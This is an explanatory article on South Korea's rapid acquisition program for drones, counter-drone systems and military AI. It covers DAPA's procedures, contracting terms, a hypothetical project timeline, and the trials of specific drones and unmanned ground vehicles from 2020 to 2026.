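# South Korea's rapid acquisition program for drones and military AI

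## The ordinary way South Korea buys weapons, and the faster routes

South Korea's rapid acquisition program is a group of procedures for getting drones, counter-drone equipment, artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technology to troops sooner than ordinary arms procurement can. The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), the government agency that buys the country's weapons and manages their development, opened the first of these procedures in 2020 and has rebuilt the program several times since. The program now has two routes. In a rapid pilot project, a company develops a prototype within two years and troops try it out before the military has formally decided that it needs the equipment. In the rapid requirement route, the military first approves an urgent need, and the equipment should reach units within five years. A project on either route can still return to ordinary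 procurement when the military wants to buy in quantity.

### Who decides what

Until 2006, eight institutions shared the work of acquiring weapons, among them the Ministry of National Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the individual services and a Defense Procurement Agency. On 1 January 2006, the government merged these functions into a single agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA). DAPA cites transparency as one reason for the change and points to its Defense Project Promotion Committee, where civilian experts take part in the main decisions on major projects. Its duties include research and development, purchasing, and promoting the defense industry and its exports.

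The services propose what the armed forces need, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, not DAPA, decide. *South Korea*, a 1998 account of the country's arms procurement from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says each service writes a statement of its needs, which then goes to the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs still made the decision in 2018. If they agree, the result is a requirement, the military's formal finding that it needs a capability, and ordinary procurement cannot start without one. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* says the ministry then reviews the requirements in light of the country's finances. The ministry also ranks them and uses the ranking to draw up its Mid-Term Defense Plan. In 2018 it planned to let the Joint Chiefs decide on test results as well, which it had until then done itself.

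DAPA can pay for a prototype, but because of this division of powers, no fast scheme lets it issue the requirement that would turn the prototype into regular equipment.

### The ordinary sequence

Officials know ordinary procurement by the abbreviation PPBEES, for planning, programming, budgeting, execution, evaluation and sustainment. A weapon passes through these stages:

1. A service proposes a requirement and the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it.
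2. The ministry reviews the requirement and gives it a place in the mid-term plan.
3. If the total cost exceeds 50 billion won, the project must pass a feasibility study, a review of cost and need that usually takes about eight months.
4. Once the project has a budget, DAPA either commissions a new system or buys an existing one.
5. The military puts the system through formal test and evaluation, which determines whether it can enter service.
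6. Production begins, and units receive the equipment.

The whole process takes about 14 years on average, according to *정부, K-드론 키운다…3691억→6015억 '마중물'* (손, 2026), a September 2026 report in the newspaper Electronic Times. The government was then proposing to double the cost threshold for the feasibility study.

Older reports give a figure lower than 14 years. Kim (2023), in *S.Korea to apply private advanced tech to military weapons in 5 years*, put the average at 12 years and expected reform to cut it to seven. DAPA also gives a figure of 12 years, for 2021, but its stated goal is to cut that by seven years, to five by 2027. The difference between 12 and 14 may come from different ways of counting, so it is weak evidence that procurement has slowed.

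The slow stages can catch problems early. From November 2016, the ministry reviewed 35 requirements under one of its checks and flagged 26 of them as needing revision or carrying risks. A faster route that skips such reviews may miss these problems or find them later.

### Why drones and software fit this badly

A warship designed ten years ago can still be a good one, but few armies would want a small drone specified in 2012. Jang (2026) argues in *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process for the Military Application* that this mismatch arises because governments built procurement systems of this kind for large, expensive weapons with long development times, whereas companies now develop much of the relevant technology for commercial customers and revise it constantly. Seok, Park and Choi (2025) similarly argue in *Policy Suggestion for Institutional Development of Rapid Demonstration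 Program* that the procedure is rigid and takes long enough for technology to go out of date.

The military also cannot easily buy an adequate version of a weapon early and improve it later. In a September 2020 newspaper column, *DAPA's 'Nominal Rapid Acquisition Project'*, Jang complained that performance upgrades took five to ten years, about as long as new projects.

Formal testing works best on a finished product with stable performance, but an AI system that keeps learning from new data will perform differently after the test. In its fifteen-year plan for defense science and technology, *국방과학기술혁신 기본계획 2023-2037* (2023), the Ministry of National Defense proposed allowing repeated development cycles and acknowledging in the rules that an AI system's performance changes as it learns. It also proposed separate development steps and test methods for AI, even when the AI is part of a conventional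 weapon. The ministry proposed considering separate data funding as well, so that developers would have enough data before they began. It scheduled the procedural changes for 2023 and 2024.

People who deal with the system judge it harshly, though the evidence for this is thin. Jang's 2026 paper reports an August 2025 survey of 58 people, 42 of them from industry. About 70 percent rated the ordinary system's response to fast-moving commercial technology as insufficient or very insufficient, and 5 percent called it effective. Companies' interest in selling to the military faster does not account for the whole result, because the 16 experts in the sample rated the need for reform higher than the companies did, at 4.81 out of five against 4.37.

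### From the 2008 demonstrations to the rapid pilot project

DAPA introduced its first faster route in 2008, borrowing the Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration (ACTD) from the United States military. The program was meant to take mature technology, have the military assess its usefulness, and move it toward the field within three years. Few of the demonstrated systems reached the field. Seok and colleagues trace this to a weak link between demonstrations and requirements, and report that critics spoke of tens of billions of won wasted. A successful demonstration did not supply the approved requirement that ordinary procurement needs, so a proven device could still be at the first stage of the ordinary process. *A Study on the ACTD Applied for Aquisition of Weapon Systems*, a review by 김 and 이 of about ten years of South Korean efforts, also found weak institutions and no systematic way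 of assessing results.

The Ministry of National Defense announced a replacement, the rapid pilot purchase, in 2018 under the name "speedy pilot purchase program", and DAPA launched it in 2020. DAPA bought existing products that used new civilian technology, required delivery within six months, and gave them to troops to try. Yang reported in May 2020, in *Introduction of Vertical Takeoff and Landing Drones This Year*, that the first four items were three kinds of drone and a portable anti-drone gun. Trials would last about six months, and DAPA promised to buy more of any item the military found useful and necessary.

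Jang was skeptical of the scheme in a 2020 column, written two months after DAPA signed the first contracts. The scheme had 30 billion won and could only buy products, not develop them. Troops' trials did not count as the formal testing that decides whether a weapon enters service. A successful trial did not lead to a production order; the product was only considered for a requirement under the existing rules. Jang thought the new scheme hardly differed from the demonstrations of 2008.

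The rapid acquisition program's purchases began in 2020, and its rapid R&D project followed in 2022. The project grew out of the Defense Science and Technology Innovation Promotion Act, which the National Assembly passed in March 2020 and which took effect in April 2021. The act gave DAPA a basis for developing new technology outside the ordinary process. Under the project, a company developed a prototype within two years, and troops then tried it. The project was modeled on the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that turns commercial technology into military prototypes. DAPA had the Defense Rapid Acquisition Technology Research Institute, or rapid acquisition institute, manage the project because the institute could recruit research staff more flexibly. The institute is attached to the state's Agency for Defense Development.

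For a time the two schemes ran side by side, one for finished products and one for prototypes. In 2023 DAPA merged their rules and calls for proposals under one name, the rapid pilot project. Since 2024 it has run the project only as research and development, and no longer makes purchases through it.

Seok and colleagues give two reasons for ending the purchases. Few products were both new enough to interest the military and ready to be manufactured and delivered within six months. Few of the purchases led to a requirement afterward, which drew repeated criticism in the National Assembly. All three researchers work at the institute that runs the surviving scheme, so they are not neutral on whether purchase or development is better. But Jang had also warned of the second problem in 2020, before any trial had finished. Moving to development largely addresses the first problem, since far more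 companies can build something in two years than can deliver it in six months. It helps much less with the second, because a rapid pilot project, like the demonstrations of 2008, still starts without a requirement.

### The rapid requirement route

In May 2023 the Cabinet approved an amendment to the Defense Acquisition Program Act that created a faster route for urgent requirements. Kim reported that it would take effect in August. The Ministry of National Defense's wider reform plan, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, had called for quicker requirement planning, shorter analysis and a reorganized fast acquisition program. Under the new route, the military approves an urgent requirement through a simplified procedure, and fielding is to follow within five years. DAPA can then skip analytical stages such as prior research and requirement verification, and go straight to a basic project plan.

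Another change to the Act in May 2023 let the chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force and the commandant of the Marine Corps run their own pilot projects. As of late 2025, the Army was preparing to start its first, and the Navy and Air Force were aiming for 2026. The English translation of the *Defense Acquisition Program Act* (2018) hosted by the World Trade Organization includes amendments only up to January 2018, so it lacks both changes.

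The rapid requirement route is the stronger of the two on paper, because it settles at the start the question that caused so many demonstrations and purchases to fail. But it may never have been used for a project. Jang found no confirmed case between its introduction in 2023 and April 2026, when his paper appeared. Whether anyone has used it since then is unconfirmed, so readers with a current project may want to ask DAPA directly.

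One plausible explanation is that the route has no budget of its own, which was the most common answer, at about 21 percent, when Jang's survey asked what was wrong with it. Weak links to later production came second, and the low profits from small production runs came third. Without a dedicated budget, an urgent requirement has to compete for money with everything else the services want. Projects on this route also still need a feasibility study if they cost more than 50 billion won. The rapid pilot project does have its own funds, about 58 billion won in 2024, but that is small compared with total defense research and development spending, which the ministry put at 5.15 trillion won for 2023.

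The choice of route depends mostly on whether the military has already agreed that it needs the equipment. Without that agreement, a company with a promising technology can enter only through a rapid pilot project. A military service with an urgent, approved need can use the rapid requirement route, at least in law. The table follows Jang's comparison of the two rapid routes and also includes ordinary procurement.

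| | Ordinary procurement | Rapid pilot project | Rapid requirement route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A need that a service puts forward | A new technology that might prove useful | An urgent operational need |
| Prior requirement | Yes | No; the military can approve an urgent one after a successful trial | Yes, by a simplified procedure |
| Time | About 14 years on average | Up to five years: two for the pilot, then two to three after an urgent requirement | Up to five years |
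| Testing | Formal test and evaluation | Trial by troops plus performance verification, which since 2024 can stand in for formal testing | Formal test and evaluation |
| Budget | Feasibility study above 50 billion won | About 58 billion won for the whole scheme in 2024 | No fixed ceiling and no dedicated fund; feasibility study above 50 billion won |
| After success | Production in quantity | A minimum operational quantity, which DAPA can order from the prototype's developer without competition; further production unclear | A minimum quantity and a first production run; full production unclear, possibly through the ordinary process |

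## Taking a project from proposal to first delivery

Before a company writes a proposal for a rapid pilot project, it has to know who would manage the work. The rapid acquisition institute asks companies, universities and research bodies to suggest technologies in areas where the military has stated an interest. An armed service instead starts with its own need and looks for a company that can meet it.

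Article 17-2 of the Defense Acquisition Program Act, one of the May 2023 amendments, gives the services the power to run such projects. Before then, DAPA could pay its affiliated bodies to run them, but the services had no legal basis to run them. There is no confirmation that the Army, Navy or Air Force has started its first planned project.

For now, it is safer to plan on the institute managing the project. It signed its first projects in 2022, and according to Seok and colleagues, those were ending during 2025. A project managed by a service would have one advantage, though, because a service later has to ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a requirement. A service that managed the project would be asking for something it had wanted from the start, whereas with an institute project, someone still has to persuade a service to want it.

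### Proposal and selection

Only about 1.5 percent of proposals are selected, according to *Policy Suggestions for Revitalization of Defense R&D Agreement System* (Seok, Park and Choi, 2024). The number of proposals was rising every year, while the annual budget stayed at around 50 billion won. The selection rate was higher in 2020, when DAPA chose 15 of 197 proposals in the first two calls for the old rapid pilot purchase.

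The budget also limits how large a project can realistically be. Jang says a typical project costs tens of billions of won, but the six projects of 2022 cost about 40 billion won in total, an average of less than 7 billion each. The smaller figure looks like the better guide for a company planning a drone.

*A Study on the Selection Criteria for Target Project* (Choi and Byun, 2022) gives the fullest account of how officials choose projects, describing two rounds under the purchase scheme. A company first submitted an application, and DAPA, the Joint Chiefs and the services checked it for military use and for overlap with existing projects. If one of them recommended it, the company wrote a full proposal. A working group of officials, military staff and outside experts reviewed the proposal, and a DAPA committee made the final choice. The committees may have changed since DAPA merged the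 two schemes.

A company has to show that the military could use the product, that it does not simply duplicate equipment already on order, and that Korean industry has the technology to make it. *A Study on the Development of Evaluation index for Rapid Acquisition Project*, a thesis on the selection criteria, lists these requirements and criticizes reviewers for considering little else. For example, it argues that they do not properly examine whether the equipment can use the radio frequencies it needs or withstand military conditions. A drone maker would benefit from checking both itself, because a drone that passes selection could still fail on either later.

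A proposal that overlaps with an existing requirement may still be accepted. Choi and Byun proposed that officials accept a similar product if it could reach troops at least three years before the planned one, or if a trial would expose faults in time to correct the larger project. They saw little point in a trial if the military already planned to buy something similar within three years. These were suggestions, not rules, but a company can use them to argue for its proposal.

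The rules set no minimum for how mature the technology must be. Defense officials measure maturity by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in use. In ordinary procurement, a project must reach level 6, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions, before it enters full system development. Seok and colleagues infer that a rapid pilot project also needs at least level 6. This seems reasonable given the two-year limit, but no written rule excludes a company with level 5 technology.

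### Signing an agreement or a contract

The institute signs an agreement (협약) with the company, which falls under public law and gives the company a state grant for research in the public interest rather than payment for goods. A service instead signs a contract (계약) under private law and pays for what it receives. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that government research agreements fall under public law, in a dispute over helicopter components that two lower courts had handled as an ordinary civil case.

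The services cannot sign agreements as the institute does, because the Defense Science and Technology Innovation Promotion Act gives that power to DAPA and does not mention the service chiefs. The table shows what this means for a company, drawing on both papers by Seok and colleagues.

| | Agreement with the institute | Contract with a service |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Grants during the work, normally covering the whole cost | Payment once the company has completed the work |
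| Allowable costs | Direct costs such as staff, equipment, materials and outsourced research; indirect costs of supporting the research | Direct and indirect materials, labor and expenses, plus general administration |
| Profit | No item for profit | Included in the price |
| Guarantees and lateness | No performance bond and no late penalties | Contract deposit and late penalties |
| Penalties for a breach | Exclusion from defense research projects; a fine of up to five times any misused money | Cancellation, loss of the deposit, a ban on bidding |
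| Recovery of money | DAPA can reclaim grants, and collect unpaid sums as it would unpaid tax | The service can reclaim advance payments; its right to reclaim overpayments based on false cost data is uncertain |
| Rights in the result | The state normally owns it, but the company may use it | The company keeps no rights in what it delivers unless the contract grants them |

The timing of payment probably matters most for a small company with little cash. Under an agreement it can receive money before it has finished anything, whereas under a contract it can claim its fee only when it has done what it promised, although it may get an advance. An agreement also brings closer control of the money. The company must keep the grant in a separate account, spend it only on approved items, account for it at the end and return what is left.

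In late 2025 the institute was still introducing an online payment system, and its staff were checking each category of spending by hand. Under such a system, a company draws on the grant expense by expense instead of receiving it in one sum.

Under a DAPA notice, the institute applies defense cost-accounting rules to officially designated defense companies and the standard rules for government research to other companies. The categories in the defense rules do not fully match those in the Promotion Act's own regulations, which Seok and colleagues regard as a defect in the rules. A defense company should agree with the institute on what it can charge, including any profit, before it signs.

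Seok and colleagues argue that a military service's pilot project does not legally count as a defense acquisition contract, because that term covers only research that DAPA has designated. If so, the service would have to price the work under general government rules, and the contractor probably could not use the relief from late penalties that parliament gave defense contractors in May 2024 for difficult research done in good faith. A service's lawyers may read the law differently.

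Disputes also take different forms. When DAPA excludes a company or reclaims a grant, it acts as a public authority, and the company can challenge the decision in an administrative court. DAPA must also tell other ministries about the exclusion, so a company that depends on civilian research grants could suffer well beyond its defense work. By contrast, a military service that cancels a contract acts as a party to a private agreement.

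### Up to two years of development

Under an agreement, the project can stop during these two years even if the company has done nothing wrong. DAPA can change the terms without the company's consent when the budget, the law or government policy changes. It can also end the agreement if another project has already achieved the same goal. This is a serious risk for a start-up that has hired staff for two years of work.

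Technical failure is less risky for a company under an agreement than under a contract. If the company worked in good faith but the prototype does not perform, DAPA can reduce or waive both the exclusion and the repayment of grants. The government brought agreements into defense research partly because a failed project under a contract could lead to repayment, heavy late penalties and a lawsuit, which gave companies little reason to attempt anything difficult.

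### Trial, military utility decision and testing

Troops then use the prototype, and the service that would operate it judges whether it is useful enough to adopt. The company has to show that the equipment helps soldiers do a real task, which meeting a specification does not prove. Seok and colleagues advise the institute to find out exactly what the service wants long before the trial, while the company can still change the design.

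A shortage of testers can hold up a good prototype. Choi and Byun interviewed the services' test organizations and found that each staff member usually handled one or two projects. The same people also ran formal tests of ordinary weapons, which generally took nine months or more. To work around this, the Army's test group sometimes checked only the main performance figures and left the rest to field units, and the Navy gave a drone trial to its First Fleet. Choi and Byun suggested that when two services wanted the same equipment, one could run the trial for both. The interviews date from about 2022, but it is still useful for a company to ask at the proposal stage which unit would run the trial.

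The prototype also goes through performance verification, which tests whether it performs as its developer promised. In ordinary procurement, formal test and evaluation measures a weapon against the requirement's figures for range, speed and so on. A rapid pilot project begins without a requirement, so the company starts work without those figures. Under the old arrangement, a prototype that had already satisfied the troops could therefore face a second round of testing.

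Since 2024, performance verification can replace that second round. Jang attributes this to a September 2023 change in the Defense Acquisition Program Act. The substitution is optional, so a company can't count on it when scheduling until the military has agreed. Software that changes after the test is another difficulty.

### The urgent requirement and the first order

A favorable military utility decision does not oblige anyone to buy, because the project still lacks a requirement. Since January 2021, Article 7 of the Act's enforcement rules has allowed the Joint Chiefs to approve an urgent requirement when a trial has confirmed that a new technology is useful to the military.

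An urgent requirement covers equipment that the military needs within about two years, while a medium-term one covers equipment needed in three to seven years. Under the procedure that Choi and Byun describe, a successful trial could lead to either. A company whose prototype passes its trial but gets a medium-term requirement may wait years for an order.

Once an urgent requirement is in place, DAPA can buy a minimum operational quantity, enough for a unit to start using the equipment, from the company that built the prototype, without a competition. This is a clear improvement on the old purchase scheme. The exemption is based on the September 2023 change and a provision of the state contract rules that allows direct purchase from a developer. Seok and colleagues count it among the main reasons for a company to accept an agreement that pays no profit.

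Production beyond the minimum quantity is much less certain. Jang notes that a first production run is possible if the urgent requirement already includes the quantities, but he regards this as settled only for the rapid requirement route. It is still worth a company asking the service to include them, because otherwise the service may have to take the larger order through ordinary procurement from the beginning.

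That ordinary process was due to change on 1 July 2026. Until then, DAPA waited for the Joint Chiefs to approve a requirement before carrying out a preliminary study of how to acquire the weapon. Under the new system, officials do the study while the requirement is still under consideration, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *방위사업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026), a draft of the matching changes to the enforcement rules. The ministry expects this to save time and remove duplicated work. Officials will also want evidence on cost and production earlier from companies seeking large follow-on orders.

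### A hypothetical drone project

Suppose a small company wants to sell the Army a reconnaissance drone and goes through the institute. This timeline is invented, but the two years of development and the overall pace follow the rules described above. The six-month trial matches the length DAPA used in the purchase scheme.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The company sends its proposal to the institute |
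| July 2027 | The institute selects it and signs an agreement worth 6 billion won |
| July 2029 | The company delivers the prototypes, at the two-year limit |
| July 2029 to January 2030 | An Army unit tries the drones, and the company completes performance verification |
| February 2030 | The Army decides that the drone is useful enough to adopt |
| April 2030 | The Joint Chiefs approve an urgent requirement |
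| October 2030 | DAPA orders the minimum quantity from the company without competition |
| July 2032 | The first drones from that order reach the unit |

The company gets its drones to the unit exactly five years after signing, and five and a half years after proposing them. Development and the period after the urgent requirement can take nearly all of the five-year limit, leaving little time for the trial and the decisions in between. If the Joint Chiefs took another year to approve the requirement, the company would probably miss the limit even with a drone that worked perfectly.

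Two of the intervals in the table are guesses. Selection may take more or less than six months, and the Joint Chiefs may need more than two months after the Army's decision. The Joint Chiefs have moved quickly before. DAPA took delivery of one reconnaissance drone under the purchase scheme in December 2020, troops tried it for six months, and the Joint Chiefs approved a requirement in July 2021.

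Suppose the Army asks for many more drones in September 2032. If the whole follow-on project costs 30 billion won, it falls below the 50-billion-won threshold and needs no feasibility study, though it still needs a requirement and a budget. If it costs 60 billion won, it needs the study, which usually takes eight months and would finish around May 2033 if it began at once. Because South Korea budgets by the calendar year, the company could easily lose a full year of production to that eight-month delay.

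The Army might not be able to avoid the study by ordering 30 billion won of drones first and another 60 billion won later. The threshold applies to a project's total cost, which would be 90 billion won if officials treated the two orders as one project.

The 50-billion-won feasibility-study threshold comes from Jang's April 2026 paper. The government planned to double it and may have done so since. At 100 billion won, none of these follow-on orders would need a study. The institute's agreements have a separate 50-billion-won ceiling, which applies to the development project and would not rise automatically with the feasibility threshold.

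## The drones, counter-drone systems and AI that were tried

DAPA and its contractors have publicized the contracts for these trials much more than the results. For most of the early purchases, public information shows what troops were going to try and when, but not how well it worked. The best-documented purchase is an unmanned ground vehicle that Hyundai Rotem supplied for a trial in 2021. When DAPA finally chose an unmanned ground vehicle for production in July 2026, it picked a competitor's.

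### Drones and jammers bought in 2020 and 2021

DAPA made its 2020 purchases in two rounds. The first consisted of four drone-related projects. Yang put the first round at about 4 billion won and the second at about 26 billion.

The first round included a coastal surveillance drone from Korean Air. Its hybrid engine combines an internal combustion engine with a battery, which raised flight time from 30 minutes to two hours. The drone could fly on the battery alone if the engine failed. Yu reports in *Korean Air Signs Military Supply Contract for Self-Developed 'Hybrid Drone'* that the military planned to decide on mass production after the trial.

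That decision is not public, but the military was still trying to buy a coastal reconnaissance drone in 2026. Financial News' *Domestic Unmanned Systems Draw Strong Interest Despite Being Undervalued* (2026) describes a controversy over Chinese-made equipment in 2024 and a 2026 purchase test that stopped when the aircraft fell short of the standard. The article does not name the manufacturer, so the failure may have nothing to do with Korean Air. Still, the 2026 test suggests that the 2020 trial had not settled which coastal drone to buy.

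The second round included three attack drones. DAPA announced the contracts on 2 December 2020, and The Korea Times' *South Korea to deploy suicide UAVs, advanced attack drones on trial* reported that trials would begin within three to six months. The newspaper Aju Daily described how they worked:

- The suicide drone dives at its target and explodes. A soldier can carry four in a backpack and launch them all within seconds.
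- The rifle-firing drone has a mount that absorbs recoil and a zoom camera that tracks a target automatically.
- The small reconnaissance and strike drone finds a target with an infrared camera and uses a laser rangefinder to work out its coordinates. It also carries explosives and equipment to resist jamming.

No trial results are public for any of the three. The military has since bought 180 Warmate suicide drones from Poland and plans to buy medium-range ones abroad, according to Financial News' *Homegrown Unmanned Systems Neglected* (2026). Those are probably a different class of weapon from the 2020 model, four of which fit in a backpack, so the purchases are not evidence that it failed.

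A rifle-firing drone appeared in a joint exercise with United States forces in March 2025, according to a photo caption in *수출 정조준"… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁* (Kim, 2026). The military held a competition for such drones in 2026, but neither of the two models entered met the performance requirements. Whether either model was a later version of the drone from 2020 is unconfirmed.

DAPA also bought a system that detects small drones by radar and disables them by jamming their radio signals. The trade publication Army Technology reported that the system had detected a drone with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square meters from 8 kilometers away. Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to radar, and a small commercial quadcopter's is roughly 0.01 square meters. A drone flying at 72 kilometers per hour, the top speed of Korean Air's model, would take almost seven minutes to cover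 the 8 kilometers. This detection came before the services began their own trial, and Army Technology gives no figure for how reliably the jammer stopped drones.

The smallest of these contracts was for hydrogen-powered surveillance drones for the Air Force. Hydrogen fuel cells can keep a small drone in the air longer than batteries can, and their low noise and vibration make it harder to detect. Giovanzanti reported in *South Korean air force to acquire small hydrogen-powered UAVs* that DAPA also saw the project as a first step toward hydrogen power for larger aircraft and armored vehicles.

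| Product | Contractor and date | Value | Planned trial | Result and further purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal surveillance drone | Korean Air, July 2020, six drones | Not stated | About six months, to April 2021 | Not public |
| Suicide drone | Maker not named, late 2020 | Not stated | 2021 | Not public |
| Rifle-firing drone | UMAC Air, late 2020 | Not stated | 2021 | Not public; later competition in 2026 failed |
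| Reconnaissance and strike drone | Apparently LIG Nex1, late 2020 | Not stated | 2021 | Not public |
| Counter-drone radar and jammer | A South Korean company, November 2020 | 4.84 billion won | Six months in 2021, with all three services | Unconfirmed |
| Hydrogen-powered drone | Doosan Mobility Innovation, May 2021 | 831 million won | Deliveries from November 2021, trial complete within a year | Unconfirmed |

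### The interceptor drones chosen in 2025

Jamming works only on a drone that needs a radio link. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) note that Ukraine uses drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming disrupts remote control. Defenders need a way to destroy such drones physically, which the military calls a hard kill.

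DAPA chose a hard-kill system for its second rapid pilot project of 2025 and announced it on 8 September. The system is meant to protect important facilities from medium-sized suicide drones. DefenseMirror's *S.Korea Launches Counter-Drone Hard Kill Project* (2025) describes how it should work:

1. The system's own radar detects the approaching drone.
2. The system launches an interceptor drone, which homes in on the target with an infrared seeker and destroys it at close range.
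3. Electro-optical and infrared sensors check whether the interception succeeded.
4. If it failed, more interceptors attack until they stop the drone.

The interceptor destroys its target by flying into it, according to The Korea Times' *DAPA launches project to develop hard-kill interceptor drones to counter 'suicide drones'*. DAPA is particularly concerned about drones that fly low enough to evade existing air defenses. It also wants to know whether companies could make the interceptors cheaply in large numbers. Cost and volume may matter as much as accuracy, because an attacker with many cheap drones could exhaust a small stock of expensive interceptors.

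DAPA planned to take bids in October 2025, spend two years on prototypes and then verify their performance, with possible deployment in 2028. It had started development by about May 2026. The rapid acquisition institute is spending 17 billion won on the project over two years, about two and a half times the average for the six 2022 projects. The contractor's identity and any test results are unconfirmed.

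The 2028 date looks optimistic. If development began around May 2026 and takes the full two years, the prototypes will be ready in about May 2028. The military would then have the remaining seven months of the year to verify them, have troops try them, issue an urgent requirement, place an order and have the systems manufactured. A trial in 2028 seems realistic, but new production systems are unlikely to reach units that year. The military could still meet the target in a limited sense by keeping the prototypes in service.

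### The unmanned ground vehicle, from 2020 to 2026

The multipurpose unmanned vehicle is remote-controlled and weighs less than two tons. It can carry ammunition, evacuate casualties, watch dangerous areas or provide covering fire. Its first trial ran on the rapid track, in the second round of purchases in 2020.

Shukla's *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army* reports that DAPA had set aside 4 billion won for the multi-purpose unmanned ground vehicles (MPUGVs). The bidders offered to supply them for free, since a record of deliveries to the military would help them win later orders. With their prices equal, the evaluation ended in a tie, and Hyundai Rotem won at rock-paper-scissors. The Asia Business Daily's *Unmanned Vehicle Competition Between Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem for Orders* reports that controversy followed.

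Hyundai Rotem delivered two unmanned vehicles in July 2021. Woo reported in *Hyundai Rotem Delivers Korea's First Military Unmanned Vehicle* that they met all 25 performance criteria at the delivery inspection. Troops then used them for six months at guard posts and in the Demilitarized Zone that separates the two Koreas. The vehicles drove by remote control, navigated set routes on their own and followed soldiers or other vehicles. They also carried supplies and performed close-combat tasks with a remote-controlled weapon.

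Hyundai Rotem announced the end of the trial and the final delivery in January 2022. Jeong's *Hyundai Rotem Finalizes Delivery of Korea's First Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle to Military* relays the company's account, which includes no failure rates and no assessment from the Army. The company had also sent researchers to the front to help train operators and maintain the vehicles, so the trial is weak evidence that an ordinary unit could have kept them running by itself.

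Although Hanwha lost the 2020 contest, the Army's specialized unmanned systems unit tried one version of its vehicle, according to the defense publisher Janes. Mandal reported in *Hanwha's Arion-SMET UGV selected for Korean army requirement* that the 5th Infantry Division later tried a successor, which Hanwha had unveiled in October 2021. In December 2023, Hanwha also took its vehicle to a United States Marine Corps training ground in Hawaii for an American test of foreign equipment.

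In April 2024 DAPA opened a separate competition to supply the Army and Marine Corps, with a budget of 49.6 billion won. Hyundai Rotem's earlier trial did not entitle the company to the order. The budget was 400 million won below the threshold for a feasibility study. It is not known whether DAPA planned it that way. Officials are considering a follow-on project of 500 billion won, which would be far above the threshold.

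Both vehicles met the military's required capability in about five months of Army tests, according to the news site Bizhankook. DAPA then planned to compare their maximum performance, but its request for proposals had not explained how it would verify or score this. Each company had submitted figures from a certification body of its choice.

The companies disagreed over how to score a vehicle that performed better in the live test than its maker had promised. According to Yang's *'Hanwha Aerospace vs. Hyundai Rotem' Showdown*, Hyundai Rotem wanted full credit for the better result, while Hanwha wanted credit capped at the promised figure. In March 2026 Hanwha went through the comparison alone. It covered six categories, including top speed and range, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha's Arionsmet Successfully Completes Army Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Performance Verification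 Evaluation Independently* (2026). Hyundai Rotem relented in early April and agreed to take part.

DAPA chose Hanwha's Arion-SMET vehicle in July and formally notified the company on the 28th. Hanwha hoped to sign a production contract as early as August, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aerospace's Arion-SMET Wins Military Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Project*. In early September, Financial News described the program as proceeding under a contract with DAPA.

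The rapid purchase took 14 months from the award to the final delivery. DAPA invited bids for the larger order 27 months later and chose a winner 27 months after that. GlobalData, a data firm cited by Army Technology, expects the vehicles to reach units in 2027 or 2028, at least seven years after the first contest. That would be about half the average time for ordinary procurement, but the average includes far more complex weapons, and seven years is longer than the five that either rapid route now allows.

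The 2027 budget could cause further delay. DAPA requested 8.8 billion won for 2027 for the 49.6-billion-won vehicle project, but the government's proposal included 350 million, about 4 percent of the request (Financial News reported 3 percent). The National Assembly still had to vote on the proposal. Hanwha said it would prepare for production as planned.

The government also cut the budgets requested for other South Korean drones, proposing 240 million won of the 43.4 billion requested for coastal drones and 4.3 billion of the 10.3 billion requested for rifle-firing drones. But medium-range suicide drones from abroad received 38.4 billion of the 40.3 billion requested. Financial News attributes the cuts to the shortcomings of South Korean technology. Those shortcomings plausibly explain the cuts to the two types of drone that failed their tests, but not the cut to a ground vehicle that passed.

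### How much of this was AI

The public record of AI on the rapid track is thin. DAPA promoted the purchases as technology of the "fourth industrial revolution", a label broad enough to cover hydrogen fuel cells. Some of the products did automate tasks that developers now often give to AI:

| Task | Product tried on the rapid track | What the product did |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing or tracking targets | Rifle-firing drone | Followed a target automatically with its camera |
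| Recognizing or tracking targets | Reconnaissance and strike drone | Intended to track and attack moving vehicles |
| Navigating | Hyundai Rotem's ground vehicle | Drove set routes and followed people or vehicles |
| Coordinating several drones | None identified | |

Older software can do much of this without machine learning, and the accounts of the trials do not specify which methods the companies used. *A Study on the Development Direction of AI Attack Drone* (You and Kihl, 2023) treats AI as a feature not yet added to the rapid track's suicide and rifle-firing drones. It describes existing attack drones as weapons that a soldier steers while watching a screen. In the version it proposes, one program would find the target in the camera image, another would steer the drone to keep the target in view, and the drone would then strike by itself.

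The count excludes two better-documented AI systems. One is Hanwha's 2021 ground vehicle, which Janes calls AI-enabled but which the Army tried separately from the rapid purchase. The other is a swarm of attack drones that can divide up a search area and decide which of them should strike. The Agency for Defense Development has run it as its own research project since November 2022, according to Bizhankook's *ADD and LIG Nex1 Unveil First AI Swarm Drone*.

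The rapid acquisition institute may have selected AI projects since 2022, but neither the projects nor what the AI does in them has been confirmed. The institute's selection notices would be the best place to check.

### What a short trial can show about an AI system

A six-month trial is a good way to learn whether soldiers can operate a system, whether it survives in the field and whether it helps them, but it is much less useful for predicting how often an AI system will make mistakes.

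Ordinary acceptance tests work because a conventional machine does the same thing each time under the same conditions. Goussac and Boulanin explain that machine learning is harder to check. Engineers struggle to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified, so they depend on simulations and operational tests. Those give only "a partial picture" of how the system performs and how it might fail. Testers who see a failure may be unable to trace its cause, because nobody can fully explain how the system got from its input to its output.

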